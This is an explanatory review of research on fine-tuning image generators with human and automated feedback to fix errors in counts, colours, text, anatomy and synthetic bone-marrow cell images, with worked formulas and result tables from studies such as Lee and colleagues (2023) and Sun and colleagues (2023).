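# Fine-tuning image generators on human preferences to make their images correct

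## How image generators work and what counts as a correct image

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or DALL-E, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model can draw almost any subject, but it still makes basic mistakes, such as drawing three dogs when the prompt specified four, putting a cup on the wrong side of a plate, scrambling the letters on a shop sign, or giving a hand six fingers.

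Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular purpose. Researchers use it to reduce these mistakes by training the model on judgments of its own images, made by people or by programs that stand in for them. The field has grown quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on one family of methods since mid-2025.

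### From noise to image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both learn to reverse the addition of noise. During training, a program mixes an image with random noise, and the network learns to estimate how to get back. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used for Stable Diffusion 3, the mixture lies on a straight line between the two:

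mixture = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.25 it is three parts image to one part noise. The network receives the mixture, t and the caption, and predicts the direction from image to noise, which is noise − image. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true directions, averaged over many images and values of t. Earlier diffusion models mix image and noise along a curved path, and many predict the noise itself. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one way of building the path.

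To make a new image, the sampling program starts at t = 1 with pure noise. The network predicts the direction, the program takes a small step the opposite way, and this repeats until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model used in *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes 40 steps by default. The early steps settle the broad arrangement of the picture and the later ones fill in detail. All of this usually happens on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, trained a separate network to shrink images to a small grid of numbers and expand them again, which greatly reduced the computation needed to train the image generator.

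The prompt influences every step of generation. A text encoder converts its words into lists of numbers. In the cross-attention layers that Rombach and colleagues added, the network computes how relevant each word is to each region of the unfinished picture and blends in information from the words accordingly. If the prompt asks for four dogs, this process does not reserve a separate place for each one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, regard this lack of a link between number words and places in the picture as a main cause of counting errors.

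### The seed

In deterministic sampling, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. A number called the seed sets that noise, so the same prompt and seed always give the same image, and changing the seed changes the image. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises produce images that match the prompt even under weak guidance (the setting that controls how strongly the sampler pushes towards the prompt), while others produce images that stray from the prompt under strong guidance.

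Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, measured how the choice of random seed affects correctness in Stable Diffusion 2.1. With one seed, objects tended to appear side by side with room between them, and 14 of 16 images were correct. With another, objects were squeezed into small areas, and only 3 images were correct. In a larger test, they made 480 images from each of five seeds, using prompts that asked for four of something, and a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. For kinds of object outside the first test, the gap was wider, at 38.3% against 17.5%.

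Researchers disagree about how far the starting noise overrides the number word in a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic pictures and then asked for 30 to 50 objects, each starting noise tended to produce a particular count, more or less regardless of the number requested. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models without any fine-tuning, comparing pairs of images made from the same noise with different numbers in the prompt. For requests between two and eight, the larger number gave more objects in 80–99% of the pairs whose counts differed, so the number word clearly affects the count in that range. Past about ten, changing the number in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's prompt preserved the layout set by the noise, but the count changed about as much as it did with a new seed, and in no consistent direction. Two newer models, FLUX.2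 [klein] and Qwen-Image, still followed the number loosely up to twenty-five.

Yue and Vance also started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noised grid that already held the requested number of objects. People found the right count in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when only the prompt specified the number. The model seems able to draw a large group once something else supplies the arrangement.

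Seeds matter for fine-tuning because a model may draw four dogs correctly from some seeds and wrongly from others, and training can then make the correct images more common. Li and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own images from the most reliable seeds. Accuracy on prompts for two to six objects rose from 37.5% to 48.5%.

### Errors that pretraining leaves

The captions are part of the problem. Many come from the alternative text that web pages attach to images. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) points out that this text conveys an image's purpose and need not describe it literally. Esser and colleagues add that human-written captions focus on the main subject and usually omit the background, the composition and any visible text. Captions rarely mention where things are, so a network learns little from them about relations such as "left of".

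To measure the effect of better captions, Esser and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of original and machine-written captions. They scored both on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check generated images. The mixed captions raised accuracy from 33% to 42% for counting objects, from 12% to 25% for matching colours to the right objects, and from 6.5% to only 18% for positioning objects.

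Counting is also hard to learn because natural photographs mostly show between one and five of a thing, so large numbers are rare in the data. To fill this gap, Zhao and colleagues pasted 1 to 50 cut-out objects onto grey backgrounds and fine-tuned three models on the pictures, whose exact counts were known. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 1,000 such pictures cut the average error from 17.3 objects to 4.9. With 500,000 pictures the error was still 4.8, and no model in the study produced the exact count more than 23% of the time. The experiment shows that adding examples soon stops helping under the ordinary training objective. It does not establish their broader conclusion that the limit lies in the diffusion architecture itself, because they trained only small added adapters and used only that objective.

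Hands and letters probably suffer for a related reason, though this is an inference from the form of the training objective, and no experiment described here isolates it. Training minimises an average error over the whole picture. A sixth finger or a swapped letter covers a small area, so it adds little to the average, even though a viewer notices it at once. The errors are common. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators found distorted, missing or surplus body parts in about 21% of the images they inspected from early Stable Diffusion models. Liu and colleagues measured 59% text accuracy for the much later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for a sign with given words.

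### Correctness and preference

A correctness criterion is a stated property that an image must have. Some criteria come from the prompt, such as four dogs, a red cup, or a sign that reads "OPEN". Prompt faithfulness is how well an image shows what its prompt asks for. Other criteria, such as five fingers per hand, apply whatever the prompt says. These are part of fidelity, which is how natural and free of defects an image looks.

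Preference, by contrast, is a person's overall choice between images, and it mixes faithfulness and fidelity with beauty, style and taste. How much each counts depends largely on the instructions to raters. Xu and colleagues told their raters that, for most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh the match between image and text. If a prompt asks for four dogs, a rater who follows these instructions may still rank a handsome picture of three dogs above a flawed picture of four. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from users of a web application, who simply clicked the image they preferred.

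Votes of this kind can fail to reflect that a requested object is missing. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, had about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare models. They judged that a preference model trained on such votes largely fails to detect whether every requested object is present. Users' tastes can also conflict with the prompt. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that people rank images higher when they consider the faces attractive, even when told to judge fidelity. Generators tuned to such preferences can override an explicit request for an unattractive face.

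Human preference and correctness overlap. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) attributes part of human preference to better prompt faithfulness, and it shows pairs of good-looking images in which annotators chose the more faithful one. Training on preference may therefore improve correctness somewhat. But if the goal is an image of four dogs, it is better to ask raters whether the image shows four dogs than to ask which image they prefer. Esser and colleagues asked raters separate questions about faithfulness, beauty and spelling, and told those judging spelling to ignore everything else.

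Criteria also differ in who can check them:

- **A program** can count objects with a detector, or read a sign with text-recognition software and compare the letters. This is cheap enough to repeat millions of times. It is less dependable in crowded scenes, where Yue and Vance found that detectors overlook many objects.
- **Any careful person** can see whether a hand looks right or a cup is red. Programs can often check colours too.
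- **Only an expert** can say whether a synthetic microscope image shows the cell type in its label. Expert time is scarce, so these datasets tend to be small.

### The training loop

Nearly all the methods follow the same cycle. Researchers choose a set of prompts, generate several images for each, collect judgments of the images, update the model so that favorably judged images become more likely, and test the model on prompts outside the training set. Some methods collect the judgments once, while others generate and judge new images throughout training.

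The test on new prompts checks whether the model has only memorised its training prompts. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports a training run that reused just 160 distinct counting prompts. On counting prompts the model had not trained on, the share of correct images rose from 55% to 94%.

A few terms recur in descriptions of the update. The base model is the generator before the fine-tuning in question. The reward is a number given to an image for a prompt, which training tries to raise. Raising it without restraint invites reward hacking, in which the score climbs and the images do not improve or get worse. Many methods therefore include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the base model:

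objective = reward − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Liu and colleagues show that for a flow-matching model, the divergence at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the new and old models predict. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

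Many projects also freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For a table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, which holds 9 million numbers, a rank 16 adapter trains two thin tables with 96,000 numbers in total and adds their product to the original table. This saves memory, and the adapter is easy to remove or combine with others.

### Forms of judgment

In the simplest judgment, a rater labels an image good or bad against a stated criterion. Xu and colleagues also asked for ratings from 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, a rater sees two images for one prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. Raters can produce many pairs at once by ranking images, since a ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. They can also mark the faulty region, such as a malformed hand, to show where the error is.

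A checklist breaks the prompt into separate yes-or-no questions. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (Singh and Zheng, 2023) uses a language model to split prompts into simple assertions and a question-answering model to check each one against the image. For "pink trees and yellow car", the trees and the car get separate questions, so a missing car lowers the score even if the trees look good.

Pairwise choices need a further step before they can serve as a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each image has a hidden score r and that the difference between two scores sets the odds of a choice:

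P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so about 73 of 100 raters should choose A. A reward model is a network trained to produce scores that make people's recorded choices probable. Scores of 52 and 51 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A high score therefore means that raters would prefer the image to many others. It does not show that the image meets any criterion, because raters comparing two images that both show three dogs instead of four still choose one of them.

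The best-known general preference models work this way. ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, was trained on about 137,000 comparisons made by trained annotators. PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, was trained on more than half a million choices made by users. It predicted users' choices slightly better than human experts did (70.5% against 68.0%), though it sometimes scored the prettier image higher even when the other matched the prompt better. The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of models. The dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) was meant for research on aesthetic preference and, according to *HPSv3* (2025), contains 798,000 choices.

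Reward models can do badly when a prompt asks for something unattractive. *Position* (2025) tested them on prompts for images outside conventional taste. Most picked the image that fit the prompt less often than the general image-text models they were built from, and HPSv3 did worse than chance.

Two older measures are common in the literature. The CLIP score converts the prompt and the image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It gives more weight to the main subject, and Singh and Zheng show an image of the pink trees that scores high even though the yellow car is missing. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real photographs. It does not use the prompts, so it cannot detect when an image has the wrong number of objects.

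The table lists the criteria that the following sections cover. In the table, DPO is a method that trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and GRPO is a method that generates a group of images for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Criterion | Who or what judges | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, colours and backgrounds in short prompts | People, with good-or-bad labels | Fine-tuning weighted by a reward model |
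| Medical and scientific features, such as cell types | Experts in the field | Fine-tuning guided by expert labels |
| Attributes and relations between objects | People or a vision-language model, comparing images | DPO on preference pairs |
| Bodies and hands | People, or a network trained on their judgments | Preference pairs or a learned reward |
| Objects, counts and positions | An object detector | GRPO (Liu and colleagues; *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*) |
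| Legible text | Text-recognition software | GRPO (Liu and colleagues) |
| Everything asked for in a long, open-ended prompt | Votes by users and a checklist judge | Reinforcement learning on combined rewards, with averaged LoRA adapters (Ban and colleagues) |

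## Counts, colours and backgrounds taught from human labels

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley applied to images an approach that had already worked for language models. They asked people whether images matched short prompts, trained a reward model on the answers, and used its scores to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5. Most later work uses other training rules, but the study is still a good starting point because its criteria are simple and it compared training with the easier alternative of generating extra images and keeping the best.

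### Prompts and labels

The prompts came from a grid of nine colours, the numbers one to six, eight backgrounds and 25 objects. Some named a single property, such as "a green colored dog" or "a dog on the moon", and others combined several, such as "two blue dogs in the forest". Five of the objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) appeared only in the final test. The grid gave 2,774 prompts, and the base model made 6 or 60 images for each, depending on the category, for a total of 27,528.

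Two people labelled the training images. They saw three images at a time for the same prompt and marked each one good if it matched the prompt and bad if it did not. They could skip hard cases, which were then excluded from training. Lee and colleagues chose this simple good-or-bad format because the prompts left little room for interpretation, and they suggested ranking images for more subjective prompts.

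| Property in the prompt | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

The base model was clearly much worse at counts than at colours or backgrounds, but the exact shares are less certain. The paper describes the label distribution as class-balanced, so the percentages may not be the model's raw success rates. Its overall figure of 46.5% good also does not match the four rows, which average about 43% when weighted by size.

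### From labels to a reward model

The reward model scores images that nobody has labelled. A small added network reads the output of CLIP, the pretrained network behind the CLIP score, for the image and the prompt, and produces a score r between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only this small network, and the first part of its loss is a squared error:

label loss = average of (y − r)², where y = 1 for good and y = 0 for bad

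A score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the label is good and 0.64 if it is bad. If people would label seven in ten similar images good, the score with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, so r estimates the chance that a labeller would accept the image. Bradley–Terry scores have no such fixed meaning. With r, two images that show three dogs instead of four can both score near zero.

The second part of the loss uses altered prompts. For each image labelled good, a program writes several other prompts by drawing a number, colour, object and place at random from the lists. The reward model must then pick out the original prompt:

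P(original) = exp(r(original) / T) / sum of exp(r(prompt) / T) over all the prompts, with T = 2

This part of the loss is −log P(original), which is multiplied by 0.5 and added to the label loss. With one altered prompt, P(original) is 0.50 if both prompts score the same. If the original scores 0.9 and the altered prompt 0.1, P(original) rises to 0.60 and the loss falls.

The extra task helps because a label covers only one pairing of image and prompt. A labeller who accepts a picture of a red dog has not judged it against the prompt "green dog", and the altered prompts supply that missing negative example without more labelling. However, the program checks only that the wording has changed, so it could pair an image made for "a dog in the forest" with the altered prompt "one brown dog in the forest", which may describe the image just as well.

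Lee and colleagues tested whether the reward model gave the higher score to the image people preferred in pairs of new images for the same prompt. It was more accurate than the CLIP score and a version trained without altered prompts. On prompts with held-out objects, it was right about 80% of the time. Halving the number of labelled images per prompt made it less accurate.

Altered prompts can also help when a reward model is already trained. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) scored each image against its own prompt and slightly altered versions of it. An image for "two dogs" got a high final score only if it fitted that prompt clearly better than "three dogs". They tested this on 7,500 images made for counting prompts, with three human labels each. Given one good and one bad image for the same prompt, ImageReward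 scored the good one higher about 66% of the time and PickScore about 73%. Combining the two models and using altered prompts reached 81%.

Much of that gain probably came from combining two reward models. Across all the benchmark's prompts, near misses written by a language model raised PickScore's result only from 76% to 78%. Adding the second reward model raised it to 82%. When randomly chosen prompts replaced the near misses, the result fell to 64%.

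### Reward-weighted likelihood

To update the generator, Lee and colleagues minimised a loss with two terms:

loss = average of [−r × log p(image given prompt)] over generated images + β × average of [−log p(image given prompt)] over pretraining images

Here p is the probability that the generator gives to an image. The first term is the reward-weighted likelihood. Lowering it makes the generated images more probable, with more weight on those with high scores. A diffusion model does not provide p directly, so a practical version multiplies the ordinary denoising error for each image by its reward. An image that scores 0.9 therefore has nine times the weight of one that scores 0.1. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) derives this substitution.

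What such training should produce is known exactly in an idealised case. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, proved that a flow-matching model that learns perfectly from weighted images will produce each image with its old probability multiplied by its weight, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose a base model draws four dogs correctly in a third of its images, and the reward is 0.9 for correct images and 0.2 for the rest. The new share of correct images is:

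(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.69

The share of correct images doubles, but nearly a third of the images are still wrong because the wrong ones kept some weight. An image that the base model never makes stays at zero probability, whatever its reward would have been. A real network does not follow this rule exactly, since it uses the same parameters for every prompt and may apply what it learns about "four dogs" to "four tigers".

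The second term is meant to prevent overfitting. Generated images for a narrow grid of prompts resemble each other, and a model trained only on them gets worse at generating images in general. Lee and colleagues therefore added 625,000 images from LAION-5B, a large web collection, that a program had selected for their looks. They also generated 16,000 more unlabelled images and scored them with the reward model. They trained for 10,000 updates, with half of each batch from generated images and half from the web, and left the text encoder unchanged.

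They then measured what each source of data contributed:

| Images used in fine-tuning | FID (lower is better) | Mean reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Human-labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Both, plus pretraining images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone almost doubled FID. Adding the unlabelled images improved both FID and the reward, and adding the pretraining images then reversed more than half of the remaining increase in FID without lowering the reward. FID here uses captions and photographs from MS-COCO, a standard dataset, so it measures harm to general drawing ability. The reward comes from the same network that guided the training, so its rise shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that the counts and colours are right.

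### What the human raters found

For independent evidence, Lee and colleagues ran a human evaluation on 120 prompts, half with objects from the training data and half with the five held-out objects. Raters saw four images from the base model and four from the fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which. They chose the set that matched the prompt better and, separately, the set with better image quality, and could call a tie on either question. Nine people judged each comparison, and the main results count only those where at least seven agreed. Lee and colleagues call this a two-thirds vote, though seven of nine is somewhat stricter.

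By this standard, the fine-tuned model won 50% of comparisons on faithfulness. The "up to 47% improvement" in the paper's introduction appears to be this figure minus the few comparisons that the base model won. On fidelity, the fine-tuned model won 10% and the base model 15%, which the paper treats as a mild loss.

Lee and colleagues also report averages over all votes, in which the gain was largest for counts. When the object was in the training data, raters preferred the fine-tuned model for faithfulness in 69.4% of judgments and the base model in 11.7%. For held-out objects, the figures were 69.4% and 8.3%, so the improvement in counting extended to animals and flowers that the labellers had never seen.

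On fidelity, these averages disagree with the stricter count. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model more often than the base model in all six groups of prompts, though the margin was narrow in some groups and the spread was very wide. The human evidence that fidelity fell is therefore rather thin, and the rise in FID is better evidence.

The faithfulness result also has limits. The study does not report what share of images had the correct count, because raters said only which set was better, and some of the paper's example images of wolves show the wrong number. The test prompts asked for at most five objects, and hardly any combined several properties, although such combinations made up 55% of the training images.

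Larger numbers remain hard even with newer training methods. *Same Layout, Different Count* tested a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium whose training had rewarded correct counts of two to four. Its score for exact counts was 0.32 higher than the base model's in that range, but only 0.02 higher for requests between 10 and 16.

The method did worse when other researchers tried it on ordinary prompts. Xu and colleagues applied reward-weighted training to Stable Diffusion v1.4, with ImageReward as the reward, and had people rank the results. The trained model beat the base model only 39.5% of the time on 466 prompts from real users, and 43.3% of the time on 90 prompts designed to be difficult.

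Xu and colleagues blame the weights, which run from 0 to 1. A bad image gets a small weight, but training still moves the model towards it, and for a hard prompt even the best available image may be poor. The four-dogs calculation shows the same weakness. However, their test changed the reward, the prompts and the length of training at once, and they used the recipe as a baseline for their own method. The result is good evidence that the recipe does not transfer easily to varied prompts and overall preference, but it does not contradict the original result on counts and colours.

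### Picking the best images instead

A reward model can improve results without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the base model and kept the four with the highest rewards, a technique called rejection sampling. The selected images were no worse in fidelity than four random images from the same model, and they won on faithfulness by at least seven votes in 46% of comparisons, close to the 50% for fine-tuning.

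They also compared the two approaches directly. On faithfulness, the fine-tuned model won 20% of comparisons and the selected images won 10%, with seven votes again needed to win. On fidelity, the fine-tuned model won 3% and the selected images won 20%.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' averages over all votes. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of judgments for the first-named option, the second is the percentage against it, and the rest were ties.

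| Prompts | Fine-tuned v. base: faithfulness | Selected v. base: faithfulness | Fine-tuned v. selected: faithfulness | Fine-tuned v. selected: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, training objects | 58.9 – 10.0 | 51.7 – 20.6 | 34.4 – 27.2 | 41.1 – 27.8 |
| Colour, held-out objects | 57.2 – 14.4 | 47.8 – 20.0 | 40.0 – 23.3 | 39.4 – 32.8 |
| Count, training objects | 69.4 – 11.7 | 67.8 – 12.8 | 32.8 – 35.0 | 32.8 – 41.7 |
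| Count, held-out objects | 69.4 – 8.3 | 62.2 – 8.3 | 53.3 – 27.2 | 26.1 – 52.2 |
| Background, training objects | 53.3 – 14.4 | 47.8 – 10.0 | 31.7 – 24.4 | 36.1 – 36.1 |
| Background, held-out objects | 55.6 – 11.1 | 62.8 – 7.2 | 33.9 – 21.7 | 33.3 – 37.8 |

Selection did as well as fine-tuning on counts of familiar objects. On counts of held-out objects, fine-tuning was clearly more faithful, but raters preferred the look of the selected images by two to one. Most of the loss in image quality seems to come from counting, since raters thought the fine-tuned model's images looked better for colours. The spreads are large throughout, so small differences in the table mean little.

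Selection works here because the base model is often right already. If a third of its images have the correct count, a batch of 16 will contain five or six correct ones on average. If each image is independently as likely to be correct, at least four will be correct about 85% of the time. If only one image in ten were correct, this would happen about 7% of the time, so even a perfect judge could rarely find four good images. Reward-weighted training has a similar limit because it also learns from the base model's images.

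On this evidence, training is useful largely because it saves computation when generating images. Selection requires 16 images for every four that a user keeps, and it leaves the model unchanged. Someone who needs a few correct pictures would probably do better to select, while a service that produces millions has more reason to train. It is also possible to do both, by selecting among images from the fine-tuned model. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* found a similar tradeoff for counting with a newer form of training. One image from the trained model was about as good as the best of eight from the base model, as picked by the judge used for the reward.

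Both approaches depend on a good reward. When Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2, a general image-text model that agreed poorly with people, to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 images, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad image that the model scores highly.

### Defects and later remedies

Lee and colleagues reported that, for some prompts, their fine-tuned model made oversaturated images that did not look like photographs. It also sometimes duplicated objects, and its images for a single prompt could be less varied than before fine-tuning. They suspected that garish images had scored well in the training data because the labellers were judging how well images matched the prompt. They proposed telling labellers to look for bad colours, unrealistic anatomy and violations of physics. They also suggested collecting more varied data and trying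 reinforcement learning.

Within the year, *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) collected more detailed feedback. Annotators marked the places where an image looked implausible or contradicted its prompt, and the words in the prompt that the image got wrong. They also scored each image separately for plausibility, faithfulness, beauty and overall quality.

Oversaturation has been harder to remove. *DPOK* (Fan and colleagues), which shares some authors with the 2023 study, found that reward-weighted training often produced oversaturated images even with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Its reinforcement learning method, which generates new images during training and includes a KL penalty, gave more natural results, but could also oversaturate without the penalty. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported oversaturation again when GRPO training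 maximised a Human Preference Score, and replaced the score with the share of pairwise comparisons that each image wins within its group.

Duplicated objects are easier to penalise when a detector counts them. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* applies a strict rule under which an image of five dogs fails a prompt for four, and the detector-based reward reaches its maximum only when the count is exact.

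Fan and colleagues show mathematically why variety is lost when each round of training uses images from the latest model. Every round multiplies an image's probability by its weight. Two equally correct images with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 start out equally likely, but after 20 rounds the first is about ten times as likely as the second. In the limit, the model generates only the highest-scoring image. The 2023 study trained on one fixed set of images, so it would have shown only a mild form of this effect.

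To prevent this, they penalise the Wasserstein distance between the new model and the base model, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists collapse onto a few outputs as a weakness of reward-weighted training. GRPO also tends to collapse in this way. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, countered this by giving a bonus to images that look different from the others in their group and by holding the model closer to the base model in the early denoising steps. At matched quality scores, their images were 13–18% more varied.

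## Medical and scientific images: criteria that need expert raters

Lee and colleagues could use ordinary labellers because almost anyone can count dogs or recognise green. *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) applied reward-weighted training to images that only a specialist can judge. Its model generates images of single bone marrow cells, and a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) judged which were biologically plausible. Such images could help train diagnostic programs, because privacy rules restrict the sharing of real patients' images and few exist for rare diseases.

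### What the pathologist judged

The base model was a small diffusion model that takes a cell type instead of a written prompt. Sun and colleagues trained it on 2,048 real images of 64 by 64 pixels, 128 for each of 16 cell types, and kept another 32 per type for testing. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, but the cells it generated looked too artistic to pass for real bone marrow.

The pathologist checked each synthetic image against seven criteria. One was inclusions, which are distinct bodies inside the cell. The table gives the other six.

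| Criterion | Example of what the pathologist expects |
|---|---|
| Cell size | Lymphocytes are generally smaller than monocytes |
| Shape and size of the nucleus | A horseshoe in band neutrophils, several lobes in segmented neutrophils |
| Share of the cell that the nucleus fills | Larger in immature cells |
| Chromatin (DNA and proteins in the nucleus) | Dense and clumped in lymphocytes, fine and diffuse in myeloid cells |
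| Colour and texture of the cytoplasm, which surrounds the nucleus | Deep blue in the red-cell line, pinker in myeloid cells |
| Granules | Small and pale in neutrophils, large and dark purple in basophils |

The expert raters judged an image implausible if it violated any one criterion. Their reasons in the published examples include incorrect cell colours and nucleus shapes. These images still scored well on general measures of realism, which do not assess biological accuracy.

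The pathologist judged 3,936 images and accepted 1,484 of them, or 38%. The rate varied by cell type, from 14% for basophils (29 of 214) to 55% for polychromatophilic erythrocytes, which are young red blood cells (141 of 256). To save time, the pathologist recorded only whether each image was accepted, not which criterion it failed.

### From verdicts to a new generator

The reward model receives the image and the requested cell type, and learns to predict the verdict by minimising a squared error. Sun and colleagues added real images to its training data, each paired with a cell type drawn at random. If the random type differs from the true one, which happens 15 times in 16, the pair is labelled implausible. Like the altered prompts of Lee and colleagues, these pairs train the reward model to penalise images that don't match the request, so that even a perfect monocyte scores low when the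 request was for a basophil.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator with the same reward-weighted loss as in the study of counts and colours, weighting each synthetic image by the reward model's score. They replaced the prompt with the cell type, and the web pictures in the loss's second term with real bone marrow images.

The paper's notation for plausibility is inconsistent. It codes an implausible image as 1, so a score trained on that code would give the most weight to implausible images. But according to the surrounding text, the loss discourages such images, and the appendix describes the score as a prediction of plausibility. The loss works as described only if the score is high for plausible images, and the results fit that reading.

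### How much the images improved

An expert pathologist judged 400 images generated before fine-tuning and 400 generated after it, with 25 per cell type in each set. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%. It rose for every cell type, from 16% to 100% for basophils but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes.

The starting figure of 21% is puzzling, because the same base model had scored 38% in the feedback round. The difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, so the standard of judgment probably changed between the rounds. The paper also doesn't describe hiding from the pathologist which model made each image. Measured against 38%, the score still almost doubled.

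Sun and colleagues also used measures that do not depend on a pathologist's opinion. They measured fidelity by precision, the share of synthetic images that lie close to real ones. They estimated diversity by recall and coverage, which both measure the share of real images that have synthetic ones nearby. For a practical test, they trained a classifier to recognise the 16 cell types from synthetic images alone and tested it on real ones. The F1 score in the table combines how many cells of each type the classifier finds with how often its labels are correct.

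| Source of images | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| Model with automatic feedback | 74.8 | 43.9 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Model with pathologist feedback | 81.0 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Real images | – | – | – | 79.0 |

The automatic feedback came from a program that checked only whether an image looked like its cell type. This feedback made the images more realistic but lowered recall, and it helped the classifier much less than the pathologist's feedback did. The full method raised the F1 score by 15.5 points, of which 11.5 came from the pathologist's verdicts alone and the rest from the relabelled real images. A tenth of the verdicts, on about 390 images, was enough for a clear improvement.

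The paper also reports that the classifier's accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.0%, compared with 97.4% when it was trained on real images. These figures look high, apparently because each cell type was scored as a separate yes-or-no question. With 16 equally common types, a program that always answered "no" would be right 93.75% of the time, so the F1 score is more informative.

The gain in diversity is unexpected because reward-weighted training tends to reduce variety. Perhaps the base model had missed much of the real variation and the real images in the loss helped restore it, but the study does not test this.

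### Cell types that the training data did not label

The original data had a single class for mature neutrophils, a common white blood cell. Doctors often need to distinguish band neutrophils from the more mature segmented ones, because a high share of bands can indicate an acute infection. Sun and colleagues asked pathologists to label the two subtypes and trained a second classifier on the labels. They then fine-tuned the generator on the sum of two losses, one weighted by plausibility and the other by the subtype classifier's score. The fine-tuned generator could draw either subtype on request.

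The evidence for this result is thin. The appendix reports a classification test on the two subtypes with 71.9% accuracy, 68.0% precision and 82.8% recall, but gives few details of how it was run. These figures are consistent with a test of 128 images, 64 of each subtype, with 53 right answers for one and 39 for the other. The overall accuracy is better than guessing, but 39 of 64 is not much better. Feedback can evidently introduce a distinction that the original labels lacked, though this rests on one small test in one study.

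### Programs that apply an expert's criteria

Many later projects have experts write the criteria and let a program apply them. *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for photographs of 20 skin diseases. A dermatologist designed a five-item checklist for each disease, covering the lesion's location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture. GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model, then applied the checklists to 1,024 pairs of generated images. In 332 pairs neither image met more than two items, and in another 295 both did equally well, so only 397 pairs had a winner.

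Reward-weighted training and DPO used the same feedback, but DPO learns directly from preferred and rejected images. Medical experts checked 200 images from each method. Without feedback, 18.5% of images met at least three items. Reward-weighted training raised this to 38.9% and DPO to 55.5%, so nearly half of the DPO images still met fewer than three.

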